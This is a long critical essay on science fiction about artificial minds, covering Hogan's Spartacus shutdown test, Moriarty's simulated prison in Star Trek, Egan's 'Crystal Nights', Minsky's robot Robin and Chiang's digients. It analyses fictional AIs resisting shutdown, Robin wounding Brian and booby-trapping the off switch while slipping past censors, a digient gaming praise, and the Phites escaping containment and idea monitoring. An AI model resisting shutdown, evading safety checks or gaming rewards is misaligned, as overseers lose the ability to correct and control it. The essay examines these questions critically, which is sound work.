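Several Goodreads readers disliked that the experimenters create the hostility they are trying to measure. They give Spartacus a survival drive, attack it repeatedly and then seem shocked when it fights back, which one reader called "odd at best". On this view, the test shows an avoidable danger, because people can choose not to torment a powerful machine.

Dyer's worst-case reasoning is a good reply to this. Let *d* be the probability that TITAN will develop a survival drive, and *w* the probability that, if it does, people won't be able to switch it off. The risk the government is worried about is *d* × *w*. Nobody knows how to estimate *d*, so Dyer sets it to 1 by building in the drive, and uses Janus to learn about *w*. If *w* is very low, the risk is low whatever *d* is. As with a car crash test, building in the drive doesn't imply that TITAN is likely to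 develop one.

However, if people lose, they still don't know *d*. TITAN might never have developed a survival drive, in which case the government would be giving up a useful system over a danger that wasn't going to arise. The planners accept this, and they are probably right to, given the harm a mistake could do them.

Dyer's reasoning also assumes that Spartacus is at least as dangerous as TITAN would be. Spartacus has the worst motive he can think of, but less opportunity to act on it than TITAN would have. It doesn't know what people are, they make the first move, and they have filled the station with hidden safeguards. TITAN has been handling people's requests for years. If it developed a survival drive, it could go on working normally until it had secured its power supply. Nobody would have destroyer drones ready, because nobody would know they were in a conflict with it.

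In other ways, Spartacus may be more dangerous than TITAN. The crew cut its power in small steps and give it time to work out a response to each one, which trains it to resist. TITAN would get some practice from ordinary power cuts, but not on a schedule designed to make it better at surviving them. It's hard to say whether this matters more than TITAN's advantages, so the test on Janus could overstate or understate the danger from TITAN.

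There is also only one Janus, so a human win would have been a single success. A shutdown plan that fails 95% of the time would still pass a single test one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that the plan fails less than 1% of the time, the planners would need about 300 successes in a row, each against a newly trained Spartacus. Krantz is more cautious on this point than some of his colleagues, saying only that a win would leave them in pretty good shape for quite a few years.

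The test is meant to find out whether a system like this could beat every safeguard that people could use on Earth, and if people lose even once, they know that it could. A win is much weaker evidence that a plan is safe. That would be fine if the government treated a win as permission to carry on testing, but Hayes says that if Spartacus fails to get round the breakpoints, they can upgrade TITAN "without any further worries".

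A result on Janus may not carry over to Earth. Dyer likes the station because it is small enough to manage, but TITAN is hard to switch off in large part because it is so big, as Wescott discovered when beating a single computer didn't count. On Janus, one spare fusion plant can keep everybody breathing while Spartacus is off. General Linsay says they could realistically build equivalent safeguards into TITAN, but the whole planet would need a second set of power stations, control rooms and trained staff, idle for years in case somebody needed them. A government under pressure to save money might not keep paying for them.

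Dyer also told Hoestler that nothing on Janus could affect the system on Earth. He may have been too confident. In its summary of Hoshino's comic *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, Dark Horse raises the possibility that Spartacus will "take the fight to Earth".

### What the planners owe to the soldiers and to Spartacus

The people on Janus, mostly soldiers, are better off than Herbert's clones, who thought they were colonists, because they know they are taking part in a test. Their officers can question the plan, which includes ways to rescue them. But most of them don't know about the nuclear bomb. Agreeing to fight a machine doesn't mean agreeing to live with a bomb that their own side might set off, and the president presumably kept it secret because some of them would have refused to go.

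Nobody at Hayes's demonstration or Krantz's briefing asks whether the test might be cruel to Spartacus. The planners treat its possible suffering only as something that might make it dangerous. Kim's software makes Spartacus react badly to losing power so that the crew can use this reaction to drive it. Hogan puts the word "discomfort" in quotation marks, and he may mean that Spartacus only behaves as if it were uncomfortable. He adds that even if it "suffered agonies of paranoia", it could do nothing about them without drones.

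If Spartacus can't feel anything, the experimenters have done it no harm. But they haven't tried to find out whether it can, even though they think the machine they are building might outwit several thousand people. They can't test a survival drive without threatening the machine, and protecting everyone on Earth is a much better reason to do that than curiosity. They could still have decided in advance how to recognize suffering and how much to allow before stopping. One Goodreads reader sided with Spartacus during the fight because its actions at least made some sense.

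### Whether anyone could plan for what Spartacus learns

Spartacus spares people because it has understood something about them, not because anyone programmed or trained it to. This idea is attractive because it suggests that a mind that becomes intelligent enough will also become kind, so people wouldn't have to solve the problem of giving it a good character.

But understanding that people have minds isn't enough to make Spartacus stop. It also has to care about those minds, and it wouldn't necessarily learn to care by studying them. When Spartacus first realizes that something is cutting its power on purpose, it becomes more dangerous, because it can then go after whoever is doing it. It later realizes that these opponents are intelligent too, and it could have used that knowledge to fight better, as generals do when they plan attacks knowing that the enemy can think and feel fear.

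Spartacus's caring may come from Hector, who protects his weaker dog. Dyer tells Hoestler that they can use the techniques from Hector's program to build the new system. The people on Janus may just have been lucky, but if Spartacus inherited Hector's protectiveness, its makers had more influence over its character than they realized, and they could plan for restraint by building it in deliberately.

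One Goodreads reader objects that nobody thinks to teach Spartacus what a human is, and that doing so would have saved a lot of lives. Dyer could answer that he wanted to test the worst case, and a machine that was already friends with the crew wouldn't have provided it. That is a reasonable defence of the test, but it doesn't justify keeping TITAN ignorant. If knowing about people made Spartacus safe, the government should teach TITAN about them long before it has anything to defend.

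It would still be hard to tell whether the lesson had worked. Another Goodreads reader says instead that Spartacus learns fear and that the solution resembles the Cold War. That would be a much less comforting reason for it to stop, because a machine restrained only by fear of the bomb may attack once people remove the bomb. The planners could learn more from a second station, where the machine got to know people before anyone touched its power supply.

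## Minds kept in simulated worlds in "Ship in a Bottle" and "Crystal Nights"

Hogan's Spartacus shared a station with its testers and could eventually work out that something outside it was cutting its power. A mind inside a simulation has less evidence, because its keepers decide everything it can see. In two episodes of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, a starship crew traps a character from a Sherlock Holmes game in a simulated universe and lets him think he has escaped. In Greg Egan's story *Crystal Nights* (2008), a billionaire breeds a whole people inside a computer so that they will serve him.

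### A badly worded request

The starship *Enterprise* has a holodeck, a room that produces solid, convincing simulations of places and people. In "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988), the android officer Data plays Sherlock Holmes there, with the engineer Geordi La Forge as Watson. According to the episode's page on Fandom, Data has memorized every Holmes story and solves the first one in moments, which spoils the game. The ship's doctor, Katherine Pulaski, says he could never solve a mystery he hadn't read. The computer's first attempt at a new mystery only recombines old plots, so La Forge asks it for an opponent "capable of defeating Data", when he meant to say Holmes.

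To defeat Holmes, a villain only has to be clever within the story. But Data knows he is playing a game and can normally stop it, so an opponent who can defeat him has to know about the game too. The computer therefore makes Professor Moriarty self-aware, and he gains access to the ship's records and control of the holodeck. The computer has taken La Forge's request literally, much as TITAN did when an engineer on the Moon asked it to remove a ridge, but this time the result is a new mind.

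Moriarty kidnaps Pulaski, gives her tea and scones, and uses the computer to find out where he is. He shows that he can take control of the ship. When the captain, Jean-Luc Picard, comes to see him, Moriarty says that he doesn't want to die and argues that he is alive because he thinks. He asks why the crew accept Data as alive but not him. Picard is convinced, but nobody knows how to make a holodeck character exist outside the holodeck. Picard promises to store Moriarty's program while the Federation, the government he serves, looks for a way. Moriarty releases Pulaski and gives back control of the ship.

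Moriarty is not a superintelligence. The computer made him to match one android, and Picard later fools him with a trick Moriarty has just used. The episodes therefore can't show whether people could confine a mind far more capable than their own. They are more useful for considering what people would owe a mind they could confine.

The producers had already argued about whether Picard should deceive Moriarty. They filmed an ending in which Picard knows that Moriarty could leave the holodeck, because a drawing that Data carried out hasn't vanished, but tells him that he can't. Gene Roddenberry, who created *Star Trek*, cut this ending because he thought it made Picard look deceitful or, according to Reactor, cruel. Maurice Hurley, a co-executive producer, thought it made Picard look clever and said that one had to be careful with such a criminal mind. In the version that aired, Picard makes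 his promise honestly.

### A ship inside a ship

"Ship in a Bottle" followed in 1993. A disagreement with the Conan Doyle estate had delayed the sequel for about four years, and the writers had Moriarty spend four years in storage. Reactor's *Star Trek* (2012), a column by Keith DeCandido, recounts the plot scene by scene. The engineer Reginald Barclay comes across the stored program, and Moriarty says he has been aware of time passing. Picard apologizes, because he had no idea this would happen. He says the Federation's best minds have tried to find a way out for Moriarty and failed. Moriarty doesn't believe him and walks out of the holodeck without disappearing.

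The computer also holds Countess Regina Bartholomew, a character programmed to be the love of Moriarty's life. He then asks Picard to make her conscious and bring her out too. Picard refuses because nobody understands how Moriarty came to exist. Inverse's *The Trek's Afoot* quotes Picard calling the "moral and ethical implications" overwhelming. Moriarty takes over the ship, and the crew has five hours to do as he asks before two nearby planets collide.

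Moriarty has never left the holodeck, and Picard, Data and Barclay have not left it since they went in to talk to him. The ship they have been walking around is a simulation he created. Picard later builds another simulation inside it.

| Ship | Who made the simulation | Who mistakes it for the real ship | Do they find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real *Enterprise* | | | |
| A copy running on its holodeck | Moriarty | Picard, Data and Barclay | Yes, after some hours |
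| A copy running on the first copy's holodeck | Picard | Moriarty and Regina | No |

Data discovers the first deception through errors in the simulation. At the start of the episode, the holodeck had made a left-handed character right-handed, and now La Forge is using the wrong hand too. The transporter, which teleports people and objects, also has no record of a test it has just run. By then Picard has given his command codes to what he thought was the ship's computer, and Moriarty has used them to take over the real *Enterprise*.

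Picard answers with the same trick. He tells Regina that the crew have found a way to beam people off the holodeck, and she tells Moriarty, who orders them to do it. He and Regina seem to arrive in the real ship's transporter room, but the first officer who meets them and gives them a shuttle is part of Picard's simulation. As they fly away to explore the galaxy, Moriarty returns control of the real ship. Barclay then puts their program into a small module that, according to TrekToday's *Retro Review*, holds a lifetime of experiences for the couple. The module is in effect a virtual machine, a device that AI researchers later used in their own stories.

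DeCandido points out that the crew never fix the holodeck's confusion of left and right. If the module has the same fault, Moriarty, a character from detective fiction, lives with a clue that his world is simulated.

At the end of "Ship in a Bottle", Picard remarks that his own universe might be a simulation running in a device on someone's table. Barclay waits until he is alone, tells the computer to end the program, and is relieved when nothing happens. This doesn't prove much, because the same thing would happen if someone were simulating Barclay and hadn't given him permission to stop the program. Moriarty could try the same test in his shuttle, and it might reassure him too. Fehlinger (2001), in *Great Star Trek*, recommended the episode to a mailing list that was discussing simulations.

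### Whether the comfortable prison is a kindness

Deanna Troi, the ship's counselor, defends the outcome by saying that Picard gave Moriarty what he wanted. Moriarty wanted to travel with Regina, and as far as he can tell, he is doing so. Nobody could have given him a real body. The crew could have deleted him or put him back in storage, where he had already spent four years aware of time passing. They couldn't trust him with the ship after he had threatened to let it be destroyed with everyone on board. The deception ended the emergency without killing anyone and gave him a much better life than he had before.

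Moriarty had also lived in simulations from the start, so he had not lost a home, a family and a body, as a human who woke up in the module would have. Telling him the truth might only make him unhappy, or give him a reason to attack the ship again.

The main argument against Picard is that Moriarty asked to leave, which is different from asking to feel as if he had left. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1974 when he imagined a machine that could supply any experience a person wanted. He thought people would have reasons to refuse it, since they want to actually do things as well as have the experience of doing them. Moriarty can't discover a planet in the module, because the only planets there are those the program supplies.

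Moriarty may also have little company. DeCandido describes the simulated officers in Moriarty's version of the ship as rather flat, and when the copy of La Forge learns that he is on a holodeck, he stands there until Picard excuses him. If Barclay's characters are like this, Moriarty and Regina could be the only conscious beings in their universe, and anyone they befriend or rescue would feel nothing.

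The deception also keeps Moriarty from asking for anything more. Picard had promised that the Federation would keep looking for a way out, but Moriarty thinks he is already out, so he has no reason to hold anyone to that promise. In a later series, *Star Trek: Voyager*, a holographic doctor gets a portable device that lets him leave the ship's holographic systems. Somebody could have offered one to Moriarty, but he doesn't know that he needs it.

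Regina has an even stronger complaint. Moriarty had her made conscious because he loved her, Picard used her to deliver a lie, and now she is imprisoned for life with the man who hijacked the ship. Whatever the crew were entitled to do to Moriarty, it's hard to see what she did to deserve imprisonment.

Picard's decision was both kind and wrong, since different parts of it have different justifications. Confining Moriarty was reasonable, and giving him a large world to live in was kind. Lying to him was defensible while he controlled the ship, for the same reason that police may lie to a man holding hostages. But a hostage-taker usually learns of the lie when the police arrest him, whereas Moriarty was left believing it. Once the crew were safe, the emergency no longer justified the lie, and they could at least have made somebody responsible for checking on the couple and freeing them if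 it became possible. Telling them the truth might still be cruel, but partly because the crew deceived them.

Deception also creates practical problems. In 1988, Moriarty released his hostage because he believed Picard's promise. By 1993 he believed nothing Picard told him, and the two sides could only trick each other. If another confined mind heard what had happened to him, it couldn't tell a genuine offer of freedom from a move to a larger simulation, so its keepers couldn't bargain with it. They would also need a simulation without mistakes, and a superintelligence would probably be much better than Data at finding any.

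Philosophers have begun to consider this kind of confinement outside fiction. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) argues that a being that can suffer matters morally for its own sake. It also asks whether people may confine AI systems to environments that people choose, and whether it is ethical to keep them under surveillance. Both questions would apply to a good simulation with a keeper watching from outside.

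### How Daniel Cliff breeds a people

Picard has to deal with a mind that somebody created by accident, whereas Daniel Cliff, the billionaire in "Crystal Nights", has planned for twenty years to create minds. He owns the only means of making an extraordinarily fast processor, a crystal that computes with light and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. He believes that the first person to create a powerful AI will be unstoppable. Evolution produced the only conscious minds he knows of, so he plans to repeat it at high speed.

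The crystal simulates Sapphire, a planet home to crab-like creatures called Phites. Daniel has made their biology easy to tinker with. Their bodies consist of visible beads that they can rearrange, so they can examine one another's organs and copy whatever works. Two parents make a child by pooling spare beads and sculpting them.

Daniel's employee Lucien Crace runs the simulation at high speed until software alerts him to something interesting. Then he and Daniel decide which Phites will inherit the planet. Once, some blue Phites have captured a pink one and opened it up to study how it breathes in thin air. Daniel chooses to keep both groups so that competition will keep them sharp. Lucien erases the other ten million Phites, leaving a few thousand to repopulate the planet. When a choice turns out badly, Daniel rewinds history and tries another.

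After eighteen months the Phites can work out what other Phites know. By the end of the second year they use tools and grow plants, and are at least as intelligent as chimpanzees, but they still have no language. Daniel and Lucien decide to make survival depend on communication. Lucien blights the main crop and then offers new food that is hard to get, such as a clever and vicious animal or a plant that needs complicated preparation. Most groups fail and starve. Lucien replaces them with mutated relatives, who usually starve too, and hundreds of millions of tribes die this way.

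The famines are worse than the erasures because they depend on suffering. The ten million Phites that Lucien erased lost the rest of their lives, but they felt nothing and didn't know they would be erased. A starving Phite has to feel hungry for a long time, because hunger makes it search for a solution. Daniel considers making starvation quicker, but Lucien objects that this would shorten the period when the Phites are most motivated. Daniel tells himself that their suffering is shallow, like a reflex.

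Eventually the Phites start talking. Daniel looks through an alphabetical list of what they talk about, and the only entry under G is grief. He reads some examples and tells Lucien that there will be no more death.

### The researcher who says no

Daniel had first tried to hire Julie Dehghani, whom he considers the best AI researcher of her generation. She tells him that a faster computer won't supply the insight she lacks. He later proves her partly wrong by creating conscious minds, but her main objection applies even if he succeeds. Evolution works through failure and death, and she asks what right they have to inflict that. Daniel says that her job would include minimizing the suffering, which shocks her even more.

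Daniel asks whether she isn't grateful to exist, despite what her ancestors went through. She is, but she points out that nobody inflicted their suffering on purpose and that people couldn't have come into existence any other way. Daniel, however, could wait until somebody understands minds well enough to build one directly.

Another problem with Daniel's appeal to gratitude is that he can only ask the survivors. Fewer than one Phite in a thousand was left after the choice between the blues and pinks. The survivors' descendants might well be glad that he made room for them, but their gratitude wouldn't show that the dead had no complaint.

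Daniel also says that if he doesn't do this, somebody with worse intentions will. When Julie asks how his project would stop that person, he answers that whoever succeeds first will be unstoppable, so he has to win. His project would therefore protect people only if it gave him enough power to stop everyone else, and his argument gives little reason to trust him with that power. There is also little evidence of a race. His rivals are working on a search engine and on software that imitates the dead, and Lucien, who worked on the project because Daniel paid him extremely well, later calls the coming war a "fantasy".

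Finally, Daniel promises that the new beings will be happy to be alive and grateful to their creator, because "we can select for those traits". Julie suspects he can't have superhuman minds that also behave like affectionate dogs. She leaves, saying it would be better to take a thousand years and get it right.

### Trying to secure their gratitude

Once Daniel has made the Phites immortal, he can no longer breed them for loyalty, so he decides to control their ideas. He stops time on Sapphire while his staff write software that spreads ideas he likes, such as mathematics, and suppresses others. Lucien calls it the Thought Police. Daniel also ends reproduction, because space in the computer is limited. Couples keep trying to sculpt children out of beads that will never come to life. Some Phites compose laments about this, but the software keeps most others from hearing them.

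In "Crystal Nights", Daniel allows Phites to kill themselves but prevents anyone from encouraging it. He has kept hunger so that the immortal Phites don't get lazy. He has taken away their fertility, which they badly want back, and lets them hope that their biological research will restore it. In a sense it will, because he wants them to learn enough about the outside world to build a bigger computer, where they can have children again.

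Very few of the Phites could be grateful to Daniel, since they don't know that he exists. He first tells Primo, who has built a computer and joked that such a machine might one day contain a whole world. Daniel appears in Primo's house as another Phite and makes it rain on command. Primo believes him, and asks whether he stopped the Phites from having children and whether he could have saved Primo's parents. Daniel admits to both. He can bring back the last generation that died, but he has lost the earlier ones.

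Primo then points out that if Daniel needed a bigger computer, he could have waited for one or left the work to his grandchildren, and the Phites' lives would have been less hard. Daniel answers that a war is coming and he needs allies. When he adds, "I gave you life. How can you refuse me?", Primo doesn't reply.

People do owe their parents something, but usually for looking after them rather than for giving them life. A father who starved his children so that they would invent something for him would have a weak claim that they owed him their lives. Daniel goes further, because he wants the Phites to learn enough human biology to make him immortal, which he thinks would "repay their debt".

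### How the Phites leave

Daniel can stop time in Sapphire, which gives him a powerful way to contain the Phites. At full speed they think millions of times faster than people, so he is much like the slow jailers in Vinge's thought experiment, except that he can freeze his prisoners whenever he likes. When the cleverest Phites begin to enhance their brains and develop a language that his software can't translate, he freezes Sapphire for six months. His team still can't understand the language, so he restarts Sapphire and relies on the unenhanced Phites, and then on Primo, to explain what the others are saying.

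He then places a monolith on Sapphire's moon that lets them operate laboratory equipment in the real world. He forbids Lucien to slow the simulation while they use it, because that might spoil their experiments. Within a day they know about as much particle physics as people do. The staff can no longer follow their work, and Primo has trouble with the jargon.

In "Crystal Nights", containment fails when the Phites create a small universe of their own and escape into it, taking the computer's crystals with them. The Thought Police had been ready to stop them copying themselves out through the data link, but nobody had expected them to take the whole computer. The resulting explosion burns sixty per cent of Daniel's body, and his staff don't know whether the Phites survived.

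Daniel concludes that Primo betrayed him. That's possible, but Primo may not have understood the plan, and the story never says which is true. The Phites don't try to conquer anyone, which looks like restraint, but they may have been indifferent to Daniel or simply wanted to get away from him. They never explain themselves, and nothing shows whether they knew that their departure might kill somebody.

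Lying in hospital, Daniel imagines owning a universe and realizes that he will need workers for it. Karen Burnham, quoted in Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009), reads the story as a reply to intelligent design. In her reading, anyone who designed the real world to produce people, with all the suffering that evolution involved, would have to be someone like Daniel. She also doubts that anyone so unstable could run a billion-dollar software company.

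### What Egan thinks of evolving minds

Egan had made a similar mistake in his own fiction. In *Permutation City* (1994), according to his 2007 synopsis, a man hires a woman to design the seed of a biosphere for a simulated universe called the Autoverse, where intelligent life later evolves. In *The Dust Theory*, his 2007 online FAQ about the novel, Egan says he most regrets having treated this idea uncritically. Some years after publishing the novel, he realized that anyone who really did this would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would have to struggle and die along the way. He adds that the fact that our own ancestors went through this "doesn't give us the right" to do it to others.

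Egan doesn't object to programmers using genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary programs and keep the best ones, to produce software for simple tasks. But he says that to breed, assess and kill millions of sentient programs "would be an abomination", and that an AI created in this way would have every right to despise its creators. His objection applies to painless culls as well as famines. *The Evolution will not be Supervised*, a text on open-ended evolution, opens with Egan's regret.

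The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has a related but broader worry. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains, he argues that people could copy conscious AI systems and run them very fast, which might cause an "explosion of negative phenomenology", or suffering on an enormous scale. He thinks a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions. It must be conscious, have a model of itself, and have states that feel bad. The model must also be "transparent", which means roughly that the system doesn't recognize it as a model and so experiences the bad states as its own. If engineers can reliably prevent any one of these conditions, the system won't suffer.

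Daniel would have trouble removing the third condition, because he relies on hunger to make the Phites think and is sure they would stay "fat and stupid" if he fed them well. Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, question this kind of assumption and look for ways to keep whatever useful work consciousness does in a machine without the suffering that comes with it. Daniel doesn't seem to have tried very hard to do this, though he couldn't have been sure of succeeding, since Agarwal and Edelman admit that there is no comprehensive theory of suffering.

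*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) discusses a stranger option, in which whoever runs a simulation could switch off a person's experience whenever pain passed a certain level, leaving a "p-zombie" that behaves the same way but feels nothing. The person would later have false memories of the pain. If this were possible, it would spare simulated people much of the suffering while deceiving them about their past. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could behave exactly like a person in agony while feeling nothing.

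*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) reports two views on what Daniel should have done while he wasn't sure that the Phites could feel. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in 2015 that people who are uncertain whether a system is conscious should be cautious and treat it as if it might be. Daniel instead takes every doubt as permission to continue until he reads about grief. Metzinger wants a worldwide moratorium, until at least 2050, on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. Egan's objection would stop only Daniel, but the moratorium would also stop Julie, who has been trying to create a conscious machine for fifteen years.

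There is also a case for creating new minds. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes the view that it would be regrettable to deprive the universe of new forms of consciousness, and the view that people have a duty not to create such minds until they can guarantee the minds' well-being. A strict guarantee seems too much to ask, since no parent can give one. But somebody who values new minds can still reject Daniel's method of creating a great many and keeping only the cleverest.

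### Which wrong is worse

Daniel bred minds through starvation, which is much worse than what Picard did. Picard deceived two people, who are comfortable, to save his ship. Daniel caused an enormous number of deaths to gain an advantage in a race that may not have existed. Picard could also change his mind, because Barclay still has the module and could open it and apologize, but it is too late for Daniel to apologize to the tribes that starved.

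But the victims of a deception don't know they are being wronged. Once Daniel tells Primo the truth, Primo needs only a few minutes to explain what is wrong with the project. Moriarty is at least as good at arguing and has persuaded Picard before, but he will never get the chance to do it again because he doesn't know he has been deceived. Egan says that an AI bred through suffering would have every right to despise its creators, but it could exercise that right only if it knew what they had done.

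Daniel also uses deception as a substitute for killing. When he can no longer erase the Phites he doesn't want, he hides their history from them and silences their laments. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) distinguishes between people who make AI systems suffer because they don't realize the systems are conscious and people who realize it but don't care enough to give anything up. Daniel at first resembles the first group, although he works hard to avoid realizing that the Phites are conscious. After he reads about grief, he joins the second. He stops the killing and pays for the extra crystals this requires, but he won't slow down or tell the Phites the truth, because he might then lose the race.

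Meanwhile, Julie has been writing software for robots that play with coloured blocks alongside human infants and learn to speak from adult volunteers. Daniel thinks she is wasting her talent.

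## Character by upbringing in The Turing Option and The Lifecycle of Software Objects

Two other works support Julie Dehghani's view that a machine's restraint can come from how people build up and raise its mind. *The Turing Option* (1992) is a thriller by the science fiction writer Harry Harrison and Marvin Minsky, the AI researcher whom Hogan consulted. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* follows people who spend more than a decade raising digital creatures.

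Harrison thought a novel would bring Minsky's theory of the mind to more people, so he drafted the action and Minsky supplied the science. Harrison and the publisher's editor left out two of Minsky's chapters because they slowed the story. Minsky (1992) disagreed at the time but later decided they were right, and released the chapters separately. He says the chapters are about Asimov's old problem of "how to keep a robot (or person) from going insane".

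Brian Delaney, the hero of *The Turing Option*, is close to building a thinking machine when thieves steal his research and shoot him in the head. Publishers Weekly's review describes how the technology he created gives the neurosurgeon Erin Snaresbrook a way to help him. The reviewer liked many of Minsky's ideas but called the book a "murky, creaky thriller". According to the headline of a 1992 Los Angeles Times article, the novel owes more to science than to art. In chapters omitted from the novel, Brian tries to get a robot called Robin to work while his companion Ben watches and asks awkward questions.

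### Robin's managers and censors

Robin's A-brain deals with the world, for example by fetching paper or playing chess. His B-brain watches the A-brain and steps in when it gets stuck. Both consist of many small programs called agents. Manager agents rank goals and decide how much time each agent gets, while censor agents block actions before Robin carries them out.

In *The Turing Option*, Robin needs more supervision than most machines because his parts don't stay as the engineer left them. His agents can write new agents, change his goals and delete files, so any one of them could crowd out the rest. Brian learns through successive repairs that something has to keep order among the agents, but whatever keeps order is another agent and can get out of control too.

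| Addition to Robin's mind | Result |
|---|---|
| A rule against repeating the same action | Robin crosses the room in stranger and stranger contortions, because every step has to be new |
| A manager that learns which goals should come first | It puts itself first, and Robin thinks about little except priorities |
| A limit of 1% of Robin's time for any high-level agent | The manager makes 99 copies of itself, and each takes its 1% |
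| A goal, which the B-brain adds by itself, of letting nothing interfere with chess | Robin cuts Brian's arm when he reaches for the off switch |
| A censor that blocks actions likely to injure people | Robin gets round it with a plan whose separate steps look harmless, and booby-traps the switch |
| A cleverer censor that looks further ahead | Robin wrecks the laboratory by blunting, cutting up or welding down anything that could hurt someone |
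| Protection against mental pain as well | Robin won't say what he has discovered about the robbery in case it disappoints Ben, and the B-brain then erases everything |

Robin can't play chess while he is off, so he develops a survival drive that nobody gave him and attacks Brian over the game. Dyer's colleagues in Hogan's novel feared that the same drive would emerge, but in a network that ran the world.

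The censors fail for a different reason. Robin can fool a censor that understands less than he does, so Brian lets the censor use the rest of Robin's intelligence. The censor then does far more damage, because it still doesn't know what people care about. Ben points out that most people would rather take some risks than lose all their freedom. When Ben suggests adding Asimov's rule that a robot must protect itself, Brian refuses to try it.

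### Instincts, and a conscience to hold them

Robin also becomes slower to decide as he learns more, and Snaresbrook compares him to Hamlet. She explains that people rarely get stuck over everyday choices because older parts of the brain settle them. Separate centres cool the body, warm it, and deal with hunger, fear and sleep, and another system resolves conflicts between them. Brian proposes copying his own centres into Robin without understanding how they work. Snaresbrook warns that if something went wrong, they might not know how to fix it.

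They leave out thirst, adapt Brian's appetite so that Robin feels hungry when his fuel cells run low, and are careful with fear and pain. Minsky's later nonfiction chapter *From Pain to Suffering* says that pain protects the body but can also take control of the mind until the pain stops. Robin seems to get mainly the protection. He learns which actions would hurt him, and Brian adds pathways that let Robin anticipate how those actions would affect other people. Robin soon notices that Ben is tired and offers him a chair.

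Robin's agents have also learned which other agents they depend on, so several will oppose any attempt to remove something they need. This stops him from erasing himself, but it might also make him less corrigible, because the same agents could resist a person who wanted to remove a faulty part.

Brian then gives Robin programs that invent other programs, and attaches them to his instinct for play. Robin thinks about ten thousand times as fast as a person, so a weekend gives him fifty-five years of thought. Afterward he is far more capable, but he soon freezes. He has locked his goals in memory he can't rewrite, because he fears that learning more might change his values until everything he now thinks good seems bad. He says that a person's basic goals change little after childhood, but that he could replace every program he has.

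Managers can't solve this problem, since they only enforce whatever goals Robin has at the time. Brian considers a monitor to guard the highest goals, but the other agents might turn it off. Putting it in unchangeable memory would prevent that, but then it couldn't learn. He decides to hide it from the other agents and perhaps have it mislead any that look for it. Snaresbrook recognizes this as Freud's superego, the part of the mind that holds a person to standards learned from their parents. She says there is very little evidence that people have one. Brian doesn't mind, because they could build one for Robin even if Freud was wrong.

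Brian also finds a theory of where such standards come from. A baby who fails to fill a cup with a fork and succeeds with a spoon learns from disappointment and pleasure which method works, but not whether filling cups is worth doing. Minsky's characters argue that people learn which goals are worthwhile through pride and shame, and only from people they are attached to. A child learns from a stranger's praise that her method worked, but from her mother's praise she learns that her goal was worth pursuing.

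Brian's conscience came from the people he loved as a child, which is the closest the chapters come to an account of upbringing. Robin would instead get his in one installation, from files already copied from Brian's brain that hold the emotions Brian attaches to right and wrong. Brian objects that he is "obsessive and intolerant" and a poor model, but Snaresbrook thinks her own conscience wouldn't fit the rest of Robin's mind.

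Just before this, Robin tells Snaresbrook that his good manners are only a means to an end. They get people to cooperate, "or at least to not interfere", which makes it easier for him to solve problems. Brian had taken the same behaviour for genuine sympathy. Robin may be describing himself accurately or too coldly, and nothing he does in the laboratory would show which. At the end of the last chapter, he asks permission to install his new conscience, then announces before anyone has answered that he will do it right now.

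### Raising the digients

In *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Chiang, 2010), a company called Blue Gamma sells digients, talking digital pets that live in a virtual world called Data Earth. Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, trains them, and Derek Brooks designs their bodies. When the company closes, Ana keeps Jax, who looks like a small copper robot, and Derek keeps two pandas, Marco and Polo.

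The digients are not superintelligent. After many years, Jax and his friends take standardized tests that compare them with human children, and Lolly writes her own programs, but as an ordinary beginner. Chiang refuses to say exactly what the digients are, which Strange Horizons counts among the story's pleasures and frustrations. Ana first thinks of them as gifted apes, and Derek later compares them to children with special needs. Like "Ship in a Bottle", the novella can teach readers more about what people owe a made mind than about how to control a powerful one.

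Blue Gamma combines upbringing with genetic selection. It generates digients from an artificial genome, and when one seems especially resentful, Ana flags it so that the company won't use its genome in the next generation. The company also limits how much pain a digient can feel, so that nobody will enjoy torturing one. Robin had to feel pain to learn consideration, but the digients seem to learn it while feeling very little.

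Their owners then teach them by praising and feeding them, with mixed results. One owner lavishly praises her digient, Natasha, for hugging a playmate who has fallen over. Natasha then pushes over another digient, hugs him and looks up for more praise. In Minsky's terms, the praise was supposed to give her the goal of comforting others, but she has learned a method of getting praise. Her owner can see the mistake because Natasha does the pushing in plain view, whereas a cleverer digient would wait until no one was looking.

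Other owners try to improve a digient's character by starting again. One owner twice restores an earlier copy of her digient after it becomes naughty, but it misbehaves again each time. Ana advises her to put up with the behaviour, or she will spend months on a digient that never gets any older.

### Why experience can't be compressed

Near the end, Ana tries to interest a robot company in the digients. Its researchers want a superhuman AI without spending decades raising one. She thinks this is impossible, because common sense, creativity and sound judgement come from experience, and experience is "algorithmically incompressible".

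Ana borrows a term from mathematics. Let *K(x)* be the length of the shortest program that prints a string *x*. The first million binary digits of pi have a very small *K*, because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a large *K*, because no rule produces it and the program has to contain nearly the whole record. Most strings are like the coin tosses. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than *n* − *c* bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program that short. Ana thinks a life resembles the coin tosses. No short set of rules would give Jax what he has learned from living with her, so a programmer can't skip the years of raising him by writing it down.

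But incompressibility limits how short a description can be, not how fast it can run. Ana knows that a company could quickly copy Jax as he is now, and a faster computer could speed up his mind. Her conclusion also depends on his education requiring other people, who live at normal speed. Chiang has made this claim himself, according to *Life experience is incompressible*, a listener's notes on one of his talks. He said that a mind can't learn from unintelligent things what it learns from intelligent ones. He also thinks that intelligence depends on having lived in a body, so an artificial organism would need a virtual world with full physics.

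The novella tests the claim when researchers put copies of digients who can read on private islands, with libraries and teaching software, and run them at high speed in the hope that they will build a miniature civilization. At first the digients keep to their school timetable out of habit, but with nobody to encourage them, they gradually stop. They turn everything into a toy and forget what they knew. They become wild but not violent, living in loose groups without leaders. The researchers add rewards and hardships, and some groups avoid going wild, but none invents much. Daniel Cliff's hardships in "Crystal Nights" did produce thinkers, but they caused far more suffering.

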